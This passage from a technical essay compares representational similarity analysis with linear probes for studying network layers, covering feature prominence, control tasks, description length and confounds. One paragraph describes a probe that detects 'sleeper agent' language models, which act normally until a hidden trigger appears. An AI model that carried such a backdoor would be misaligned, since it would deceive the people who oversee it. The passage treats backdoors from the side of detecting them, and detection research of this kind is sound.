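With no penalty, the probe treats the two properties alike. As λ grows, the factor approaches lᵢ/λ, which is proportional to the variance, and the ratio approaches 9, which is also the ratio of the two alignments. A ridge probe therefore falls between the two measures, and prominence affects its results more as λ increases.

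However, the penalty does not necessarily change a probe's accuracy. Even at λ = 100, the predictions for number have the correct sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign still gets every word right. In a real layer, though, the labels are seldom perfectly balanced against every other property. Variation from more prominent properties then affects the predictions of a heavily penalised probe and can outweigh the small correct part.

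In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove a more general link between distances and decoding. They give two networks the same inputs and assign each input a random target value, uncorrelated with the others. For each network, they find the linear readout w that maximises its match to the target minus a penalty of ½wᵀ(aC + bI)w, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and I is the identity matrix. The first term penalises the activity of the readout and the second penalises the size of its weights. The agreement between the networks is the dot product of the two readouts' outputs across the inputs. If a = 0, the average agreement over random targets, normalised by each network's average agreement with itself, equals linear CKA.

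Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives a measure based on canonical correlations. Like an unpenalised probe, this measure does not depend on variance. Setting a = 1 and b = λ gives the readouts of ridge regression.

The distances between activation vectors therefore contain information about decoding. But the theorem is about how well two networks' readouts agree, averaged over arbitrary targets, not how accurate either readout is. High CKA between two layers therefore does not guarantee that a probe can read a particular property from both. To compare a network with a hypothesis, one can treat the labels y as a second "network" with a single unit. Linear CKA then reduces to the formula for A, with each pattern weighted by its variance.

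### A network that learned two features equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether training produces gaps of this kind, which a constructed example cannot show. They trained networks on features they had designed. The first was a small multi-layer perceptron, a plain chain of layers, whose input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were irrelevant. By the end of training, the network reported both features perfectly on new inputs.

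They then examined the penultimate layer. The output layer computes each answer from a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so it is a pair of linear probes. Its perfect accuracy shows that both features are linearly decodable. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Since both features are balanced and independent, the formula for A implies that alignment with the hard feature is at most about a tenth of alignment with the easy one.

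When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activation vectors along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect. When they kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but on the hard one it was at chance until they kept at least four directions.

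They give two reasons for the gap. First, networks learn simple features early, and features learned early take up more variance. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activations, which spread the variance over more directions. For a linear feature, all the natural ways of computing it are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

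Two manipulations tested these reasons. The first trained the network on the hard feature before the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated, which suggests that the order of learning is only part of the cause. The second replaced the hard feature in the regression with a separate category for each of the 16 possible settings of its four inputs, so that any function of those inputs, including intermediate steps, counted toward the hard feature. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and the hard feature was sometimes slightly ahead. In this network, the two reasons together account for the difference.

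The second reason is a problem for anyone writing a hypothesis matrix, because the matrix can describe the feature correctly but be wrong about the steps the network uses to compute it. A matrix for the hard feature puts an input with one active unit at distance 0 from an input with three, because both sums are odd. A network that first adds up the four inputs may represent these two cases differently. The resulting distances count against the hypothesis, even though they arise from computing that feature.

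Lampinen and colleagues found similar gaps in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, that answered questions about sentences from an artificial grammar of English. Near the output, the identity of a noun accounted for much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones. This is partly because a feature present in 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.09, against 0.25 for one present in half of them, so it would account for less even if it shifted the activation vector equally far. Features that are easier to learn do not always account for more variance. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers) learned colour more easily than shape, but shape accounted for more variance. All of these networks were small and their data artificial,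 so the figures of 50% and 5% may not be typical of large models. But they show that a network can perform equally well on two features even when one is ten times as prominent as the other.

This also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare a network that computes both features with networks that compute only one. The network that computes both looked very similar to those that compute only the easy feature and very different from those that compute only the hard one. Even networks trained on the hard feature alone did not look particularly similar to each other.

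### Readable features in random networks

Probes can also read properties from untrained networks, which is why researchers use the untrained baseline. A linear probe read the easy feature from Lampinen and colleagues' untrained perceptron with at least 98% accuracy. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues converted two hidden numbers into 256 randomly chosen cosine functions and fed these into a small network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, but their share of the layer's variance levelled off near 20%. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of a quantity can approximate almost any smooth function of it, including the quantity itself.

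Training the network to report the two numbers made them more prominent. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, their share of the variance rose to 78% under ordinary training and to 99% with strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights throughout the network. The probe's R² was 1.000 in both cases. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected this because an output layer needs large weights to read a low-variance direction. Weight decay therefore favors networks in which the relevant directions have high variance. A penalty on large weights also separates animacy from number in the ridge example.

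They report that six pretrained vision transformers have more structure than a random network but far less than a layer whose variance mostly follows the properties of the scene. On three standard collections of artificial images, the properties that a probe could read again differed from those that accounted for variance. However, the measure of variance is linear, so a layer that arranges a property faithfully along a curve also gets a low share. Hypothesis matrices can allow for some such curves, as the circular rule for orientations did in the previous section.

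### Geometry and difficulty in reasoning models

Geometry and linear probes also give different results in larger models, although the evidence concerns a different kind of geometry. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) compared six language models trained to reason at length with matched models without that training. Each model worked on 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it.

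Their main measure is how direct a path a layer's activation vector takes while the model writes out its solution. They recorded the vector at every tenth token (a word or part of a word) and divided the straight-line distance from the first vector to the last by the length of the whole path, so a perfectly straight path would score 1. Long paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons, and harder problems lead to longer solutions. To correct for this, they subtracted the directness predicted by a regression on the logarithm of solution length, then computed the rank correlation between the remainder and difficulty.

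On programming problems, the median correlation was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. Harder problems therefore tended to have straighter paths than solution length would predict, but only in the reasoning models. Without the correction for length, the reasoning models' median was −0.73. Ridge probes were also trained to predict difficulty from the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, before the solution began. The difference in probe performance between reasoning models and their counterparts was close to zero and changed sign from pair to pair. Probes on activations during the solution did worse for the reasoning models. The difference in median correlation was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and nearly absent in the logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24).

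Directness describes the path for a single problem, and the study does not compare distances between problems, so this is not an RSA result and provides no evidence that difficulty is more prominent in reasoning models. The study does show that a geometric measure can separate two groups of models when linear probes for the same variable do not. That finding is specific to programming, and Gjølbye and colleagues note that directness is sensitive to the method of correcting for length.

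### Prominence as a fact about the layer

If a network can use a feature perfectly when it accounts for only 5% of the variance, it is reasonable to ask why the other 95% matters. Kornblith and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this objection but reject its conclusion. Suppose someone stretches a layer's activations along some directions, shrinks them along others, and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. The network's output stays the same for every input, even though the prominence of its features has changed. Prominence therefore seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

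They reply that training is sensitive to scale even if the finished network is not. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, progresses fastest along the directions in which a layer's input varies most. If training stops early, or if there are many equally good solutions, the scale of the input affects which solution the network reaches. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points have similar directions of large variance, and so similar distances between inputs, which would be unlikely if the scale were an accident.

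Lampinen and colleagues provide direct evidence that a feature's prominence in a layer affects what new classifiers learn from that layer's activations. They trained new classifiers on the activations of their networks, with a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. They also found that a smaller change to the activation vector could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature than about the easy one, so a feature with little variance may be more vulnerable to disturbance.

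Variance is an imperfect guide to importance, but ignoring it doesn't produce a better one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the output of their two-feature network depends on at most two directions in the penultimate layer, so a measure that weighted all directions equally would mostly reflect ones that are irrelevant to the network's final answers. They also partly defend the misleading comparison between networks, since the two-feature network and the easy-feature networks look alike because they share a computation.

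An RSA score can support the claim that a property is among the main differences between a layer's responses to a set of inputs. A probe's accuracy can't, because it would be the same if the property accounted for a thousandth of the variance. But the claim depends on the chosen inputs. If the list contained only *cat* and *cats*, grammatical number would account for all of the variance, even in a layer where it accounts for a tenth when the hammers are included.

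## The case for doing without a probe, premise by premise

If probes and RSA measure different things, researchers can choose the one that fits their question. But part of the case for RSA is that probes are unreliable even at their own job. Belinkov treats RSA as a kind of probe without parameters and suggests using such methods where possible, because they avoid some of the doubts about what a probe has learned. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

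1. A probe's accuracy mixes what the layer holds with what the probe learned from the labels.
2. RSA fits nothing, so it cannot memorise.
3. Probe accuracies bunch together near 100%, while RSA scores show differences of degree.
4. RSA needs fewer labelled inputs and less computation.

### Accuracy mixes the layer with the probe

A linear classifier in d dimensions has d weights and one constant. It can fit any +1 or −1 labels, even random ones, on d + 1 points that do not all lie in one flat subspace of d − 1 dimensions. Requiring the weighted sum plus the constant to equal each point's label gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always have a solution for such points. In a plane, for example, a line can divide three points in any way if they are not in a row. With four points it sometimes fails, e.g. when one pair of opposite corners of a square is labelled +1 and the other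 pair −1.

A layer of the language model ELMo has 1,024 units, so a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 1,025 activation vectors. With more vectors, the share of labellings it can fit falls gradually. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with twice as many vectors, a linear classifier can still fit half of all possible labellings.

Held-out inputs expose this kind of fit, but a held-out sentence can still contain words from the training data. A probe trained on *dog* can repeat the label it learned for that word, even if the layer holds nothing about parts of speech beyond the identity of each word.

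Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise arbitrary tags. They used the Penn Treebank, text in which annotators marked each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random tag every time it appeared, so *dog* might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were as follows.

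| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to ten intermediate sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right in sentences it had not seen. It could therefore have solved much of the real task by memorising, though this does not show that it did. The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly went unused on the real task.

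Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and guess the tag from it.

### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property from a layer and learning the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activation vector R and the property T:

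I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting this error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the property, and the probe with the lowest error gives the tightest bound. On this view, restricting a probe to make it selective only makes the estimate worse.

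They also object to the control task. It removes ambiguity by giving each word a single label, so *love* must always be a noun or always a verb, and a look-up table solves it as well as anything can. A researcher who maximises selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The reply creates a problem for defenders of probes. Pimentel and colleagues show that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. The same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps sentences distinct, so perfect probes could not rank such layers. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the network. They recommend that researchers instead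 define "ease of extraction", which is what Hewitt and Liang were trying to capture.

Real probes can also underestimate the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's vector determines the word, so it cannot hold less information than the fastText vector. Yet the probes' estimate of part-of-speech information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data.

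Selectivity has problems too, because it depends partly on how easily a probe can tell words apart in a given layer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The score on random tags was lower on the copy, at 36% instead of 49% for the linear probe and 46% instead of 70% for a probe with hidden layers, so the score does not depend only on the probe.

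Selectivity can even be negative for a property that the layer represents. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), this happened at every checkpoint of two language models for two properties of a word's place in the syntax tree. The probe did better on arbitrary labels attached to words than on the true values, because word identity was easier to read. Selectivity still rose steadily during training.

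A control works best when it matches the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activation vectors taken at different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could score well by detecting each vector's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

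Some researchers argue that simple probes do not need such controls. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, gives several reasons for omitting them, including the low capacity of a single linear layer. But low capacity alone is not much reassurance when words recur, as Hewitt and Liang's 71% result shows.

The premise is right about raw accuracy, but it supports adding controls more than it supports giving up probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists control tasks among the standards for probing studies, along with using the simplest adequate probe and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

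### RSA fits nothing, so it cannot memorise

An RSA score has no weights to train, so it cannot learn a separate label for each word. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), which compares RSA with probes on models of spoken language, names one exception. An utterance produces many activation vectors, which the researcher has to pool into one. If the researcher trains the pooling weights, RSA has fitted parameters and needs held-out inputs, as a probe does.

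RSA trains no classifier, but it can still give arbitrary labels a positive score. A layer that encodes only word identity might give every occurrence of a word the same vector and place all different words equally far apart. If 100 words occur ten times each and are randomly assigned to ten groups of ten, a linear probe trained on one occurrence of each word can label all the other occurrences correctly. The RSA score for these groups is 0.29 (Pearson). This score comes entirely from pairs of occurrences of the same word, which are at distance 0 in both the layer's and the labels' distance matrices. Without these pairs, the layer's distances are all equal, so no correlation can be computed.

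In this layer, a grammatical grouping of the same size would also score 0.29, and the probe would also classify it perfectly, so neither result would distinguish it from the random groups. RSA therefore needs a control too, though it is less prone to this problem because a researcher can leave out repeated words and because, unlike the probe's accuracy, its score does not rise with more training examples.

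Researchers' choices can also work like fitting. Someone who tries twelve layers, three distances and two ways of pooling has 72 scores to choose from. If the 72 tests were independent and the hypothesis were unrelated to the network, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 97.5%. Scores from neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

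A modified shuffle test corrects for this. After each shuffle of the labels, the researcher recomputes all 72 scores and keeps the largest. The best original score has to exceed nearly all of these maxima. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer and distance on half of the inputs and report the score on the other half. Either method works only if the researcher keeps track of every option tried.

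Choosing among 72 options still gives much less freedom than training a probe. The choice amounts to about six bits, so 72 fixed classifiers could cover every yes-or-no labelling of at most six inputs. One linear probe on 1,024 units can cover every such labelling of 1,025 inputs. Researchers who use probes also have to choose a layer, a way of pooling, and the probe's settings.

The choice of distance sometimes matters little. Papadimitriou and Prince used a distance based on the rank order of each vector's components, because a few oversized components with little influence on a model's behaviour can distort other measures. They repeated their semantic analyses with Euclidean and cosine distance and got nearly identical results. Lampinen and colleagues found that RSA favoured the easy feature with both cosine and Euclidean distance. These results may not hold in other layers. *No Universal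 Winner in Model Selection* (2025), a comparison of RSA with regression, warns that the distance measure and the preprocessing determine which structure the analysis tests.

Researchers have the most freedom in designing the hypothesis matrix. Lepori and McCoy built each of their matrices to represent one kind of context word and ignore the rest, so the set of candidates was small and came from linguistic theory. A graded matrix leaves more room for adjustment. If a researcher changes a cell from 0.25 to 0.4 because the score improves, that value is a fitted parameter, and the researcher needs to check the score on new inputs.

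RSA is much harder to overfit than a probe, and it can't memorise labels one by one. Its score can still be too high if inputs are repeated or if researchers make analysis choices after seeing the results.

### Probes saturate, while RSA gives degrees

Many properties of a word depend mostly on the word itself. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing the word's fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits, and knowing its BERT vector reduced it to 0.23. A probe can therefore do well on any layer that preserves the identity of words, and better layers can improve its results only slightly.

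Differences between good layers can be smaller than the noise from training the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained the same probe on two ELMo layers with different random seeds. The first layer scored higher with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and the second scored higher with another (97.48% against 97.38%).

Selectivity does not always help to compare layers. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks trained on formal problems reached an accuracy of 1.000 on a nested-bracket task and at least 0.9997 on sequence parity. Control probes stayed at the baseline, between 0.498 and 0.502 for parity. Memorisation was not an issue, but accuracy and selectivity were both at their ceiling, so neither could rank the layers.

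Voita and Titov propose measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it predicts the labels. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the activation vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none. But the receiver does not start with the trained probe, so the bits needed to share it also count toward the total, which is called the description length.

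One method, the online code, avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any model. Both sides train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retraining after each block on everything sent so far. A property that a probe can learn from a few examples gets a short code.

This invented example has 1,000 inputs with two equally common labels, and two layers, A and B. For simplicity, the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

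| Inputs | Probability, layer A | Bits, layer A | Probability, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Total | | 139 | | 247 |

By the last block, the probes are equally accurate, so a standard accuracy test would not distinguish the layers. The description length does, because the probe for layer B needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

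The other method, the variational code, includes the cost of the probe's weights directly. The two sides agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights. The sender then finds a distribution β that fits the labels, and the description length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) ]

The first term measures how far β departs from α, in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels yᵢ given the activation vectors hᵢ, with weights drawn from β. Weights that can stay vague add few bits to the first term, while weights that need precise and unusual values add many. Training removes units that add more bits than they save in encoding the labels, so it also shows how large a probe the task needs.

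Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. In ELMo's first layer, their probe had an accuracy of 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code gave similar figures (96 and 515). The probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. In the embedding layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was 1.6 times as long.

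Description length was also more stable than accuracy. In ten probe settings on the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The first two layers above the embeddings also had clearly different description lengths, at 85 and 103 kilobits, and their order was the same across five seeds.

Belinkov notes that description length still depends on the kind of probe and on the data set. Its scores also mean something different from RSA scores, because a property can be easy for a probe to learn without being prominent. Saturation is therefore a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but it favours RSA only if the researcher wants to know about prominence.

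### RSA needs less data and computation

The number of distances grows with the square of the number of inputs, whereas the computation needed for one pass of probe training grows linearly. The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 labelled words. The approximate multiplication counts below are for ELMo, with 1,024 units per layer, and a probe that makes 40 passes over the data, the usual limit in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

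| Analysis | Words | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for 45 tags | 950,028 | 3.5 trillion |
| RSA on all pairs | 950,028 | 460 trillion |
| RSA on a sample | 3,000 | 4.6 billion |

RSA on all pairs would take over 100 times as much compute as the probe, and the distances would fill 1.8 terabytes at four bytes each. RSA on 3,000 words, the sample size that Papadimitriou and Prince used, takes about a thousandth as much compute as the probe. A test with 1,000 shuffles roughly doubles that. The reduction comes from using fewer words, which one can also do when training a probe.

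A researcher can avoid the quadratic growth when using squared Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation with a category matrix. The sum of the distances between all pairs in a class of m inputs equals m times the sum of their squared distances from the class mean, so one pass over the data is enough to compute it. The spread of the distances follows from the covariances of the units and the sum of the fourth powers of the inputs' distances from the overall mean. The computation for these also grows linearly with the number of inputs. A rank correlation still requires the whole list of distances.

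For current models, how much computation either analysis takes seldom matters. Running a language model with seven billion weights over 950,028 words takes at least 6,600 trillion multiplications, many times more than either the probe or RSA on all pairs.

The number of labels matters more. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use a bound from learning theory to estimate how many labels a probe needs. For a layer with 4,096 units, they calculate that about 40,000 training examples bring a linear probe within five percentage points of the best possible one, with near certainty. But they miscount the possible probes. They multiply 2³², the number of values each weight can take, by the number of weights, when they should raise 2³² to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, the formula requires about 73 million examples, which is too many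 to be a useful guide.

They compared BERT with a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text, using probes trained to detect whether two words in a sentence had swapped places. With 1,024 training sentences and 256 test sentences, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models. When the probes instead identified the tense of a sentence, they needed 16,384 training sentences and 4,096 test sentences to distinguish BERT from simple averages of word vectors. The number of labels needed thus depends heavily on the size of the difference. Hewitt and Liang also found that training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, but made probes for syntactic links much less accurate.

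RSA can work with a few dozen or a few hundred inputs, fewer than the number of units in most layers. An unpenalised linear probe would fit any labels on a set that small. However, RSA scores from small samples are also uncertain.

Some probes also need very little data. A difference-in-means probe uses the difference between the average activation vectors of two classes as its direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that such a probe has no capacity to tune. Its weakness, as the paper's title indicates, is that the direction depends on the prompts used to build it. RSA's advantage is therefore largest for small sets of carefully chosen inputs, or for hypotheses that come as distances rather than labels, such as human similarity ratings. The advantage does not hold for large annotated collections or against every kind of probe.

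### What probes offer in return

A linear probe leaves the researcher with a direction in activation space, given by its weights w. One can look for inputs that lie far along it, or remove it from an activation vector h by computing

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then observe how the network's output changes. Adding a multiple of w instead of removing it may push the network the other way. An RSA score is a single number about a set of inputs, so it provides nothing to add or remove.

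Probes can also classify a single new input. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The detector's direction came from the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts. These could be as simple as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and they included no example of the trigger. The detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale as the reasoning probes. The difference was probably prominent, since its builders attributed the detector's success to how far apart the two kinds of activation lay. RSA might have revealed that separation, but it would not have shown whether a new prompt contained the trigger.

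Finally, probes can find information that only weakly affects the distances between activations, such as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. Failure to find a property proves little with either method. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher took the activations. A low RSA score shows even less, because the property may still be linearly decodable there.

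## Confounded hypotheses and how to separate them

The words *cat*, *cats*, *hammer* and *hammers* have three, four, six and seven letters. Suppose a layer has a single unit whose activation is the number of letters in the word. In the order of the earlier tables, the squared distances are then 1, 1, 9, 9, 16 and 4, and their correlation with the animacy matrix is 0.75. The layer encodes only word length, but a researcher who saw only this score might conclude that it groups words by animacy. Word length is a confound here because its distances correlate with those of the hypothesis and can produce the score on their own.

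Probes have the same problem. On this layer, a threshold at five letters sorts all four words correctly into animals and tools. Confounds are seldom this perfect in larger collections, but imperfect ones can still mislead a probe. Suppose half the words in a long list are animals, 85% of the animal words are short, 85% of the tool words are long, and a layer encodes only whether a word is short or long. A probe for animacy then reaches 85% accuracy on new words. The RSA score for animacy is 0.49, the square of the 0.7 correlation between the two labels. The correlation is squared because the two matrices match on a pair only if both words follow the pattern or both break it. Weak confounds therefore affect an RSA score less than they affect a probe's accuracy. If both percentages were 60%, the probe would reach 60% accuracy, but the RSA score would be only 0.04.

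### The mimic effect

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built systems that relied on different features and still obtained high RSA scores between them. They call this the mimic effect.

The simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues uses 100 points in a plane, in two clusters of 50. In one system, the similarity of two inputs depends on the distance between the points, and in the other it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), points that are far apart also lie in different directions from the origin, so the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. When the clusters are centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), both lie in the same direction, and the correlation is low. The systems are the same in both cases. They call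 this dependence on the choice of stimuli the modulation effect.

They then trained an image classifier, VGG-16, on photographs in ten categories and measured the median distance between each pair of categories in its last convolutional layer. They also made a copy of the photographs in which the location of a single pixel indicated the category. A search procedure chose ten locations whose distances from one another had a rank correlation of over 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. Networks trained on the marked photographs relied entirely on the pixel, so they classified marked test images perfectly and unmarked ones at close to chance.

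On marked images, the RSA score between a pixel-reading network and a normal one was about as high as between two normal networks. The scores were much lower when the distances between the pixel locations were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's distances. On unmarked images, all the pixel-reading networks scored low. These scores came from 50 images, five per category, which Dujmović and colleagues chose because their activations were typical of the category.

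The pixel identified the category in every arrangement, so a probe for category could have succeeded in all of them. A high RSA score also required the right distances between categories. A graded hypothesis matrix, which might predict that cats are closer to dogs than to ships, is therefore harder to match by accident than a simple category matrix. Any code that keeps the categories apart can fit the simple matrix.

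Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The recordings came from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers arranged small patches to match the distances between the brain responses. Networks that relied on these patches matched the monkeys' brain responses about as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.38 for the difference). An earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports that the networks relying on patches matched better than normal networks when the analysis compared single images instead of category averages.

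A confound can produce a high score even when it isn't fitted to the brain distances. For human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, following the hierarchy of the six categories instead of the brain distances. The pixels for animate things were close together, and within that group the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained with these pixels scored about as high as normal ones (p = 0.65), while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored lower. Natural features could follow the same hierarchy. For example, dogs and cats are more alike in texture and colour than either is like an aeroplane.

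These experiments show that confounds can produce high scores, but not that they did so in earlier studies, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide more direct evidence from the same macaque recordings. They found that much of the networks' success in predicting the neural responses came from the image backgrounds, not the objects. That success was measured by regression, so the problem is not specific to RSA.

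### What carries over to a hypothesis matrix

In all of these comparisons, both systems could be using any of many features. With a hypothesis matrix, the researcher knows exactly what one of the two matrices represents. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this use of RSA, but criticize comparisons where the target matrix comes from a complex system responding to complex stimuli.

But what the network represents remains uncertain. A matrix that separates animate from inanimate things, and faces from bodies, would probably fit the networks trained on hand-placed pixels, although they respond only to the pixel's position. The modulation effect also applies here, since changing the set of inputs can strengthen or remove the correlation between the hypothesis and a confound.

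With a hypothesis matrix, the researcher can check for confounds before running the network. They can compute matrices for word length, frequency, brightness or any other property they can name, and correlate each one with the hypothesis matrix.

### Crossing the attributes

The most direct remedy is to choose inputs for which the hypothesis and the confound predict different distances. In a crossed design, every value of one attribute occurs with every value of the others. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used 256 images to cover every combination of four features with four levels each. Its matrices correlated at about −0.007 instead of exactly zero because the analysis leaves out each input's pair with itself, which would match on every attribute. The animacy and number matrices correlate at −0.5 for the same reason.

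Crossed designs grow quickly as features are added. A fifth feature with four levels would have required 1,024 images. Researchers can still cross the few attributes that matter most, as some studies of vision networks have done with shape and category.

Some attributes cannot all vary independently. *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities along the dorsal visual stream* analysed brain responses to arrays of dots with matrices for five quantities: number, average dot size, total dot area, the area of the field containing the dots, and density. Total dot area is the number of dots times their average size, and density depends on number and field area. The study varied number, dot size and field area independently. Its main analysis included all five matrices, and another included only the matrices for those three quantities.

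With natural words, a researcher can often match the items instead. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) studied whether word embeddings reflect concreteness, the difference between words like *table* and words like *justice*. They chose eight concrete and eight abstract German nouns with similar frequency, length and spelling. They also chose eight frequent and eight infrequent nouns with similar concreteness, length and spelling, and added eight more nouns to complete the set of 40. They could not separate concreteness from imageability, or how easily a word evokes a mental picture, because the two correlated at 0.93 across the 40 words.

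### Partial correlation and partial determination

When the inputs don't fully separate two properties, a partial correlation can adjust for the overlap. Let D be the network's distances, H the hypothesis and C the confound. The partial correlation is

r(D, H | C) = (r_DH − r_DC · r_HC) / √( (1 − r_DC²)(1 − r_HC²) )

The partial correlation between D and H, given C, is the correlation between what remains of D and H after linear regression removes C from both. In the four-word example, the layer's distances correlate at −0.41 with the number matrix and at 0.995 with the animacy matrix, and the two matrices correlate at −0.5 with each other. The partial correlation for number, given animacy, is exactly 1.

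Iaia and colleagues used partial rank correlations to control for frequency, length and spelling. The scores for concreteness ranged from 0.30 for the fastText embeddings to a non-significant 0.06 for GPT-2. The controls changed the five models' scores by at most 0.01, probably because the words were matched in advance, which left little for the adjustment to remove.

The coefficient of partial determination measures how much the hypothesis reduces the error of a regression that already includes the confound:

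R²_partial = (e_C − e_C+H) / e_C

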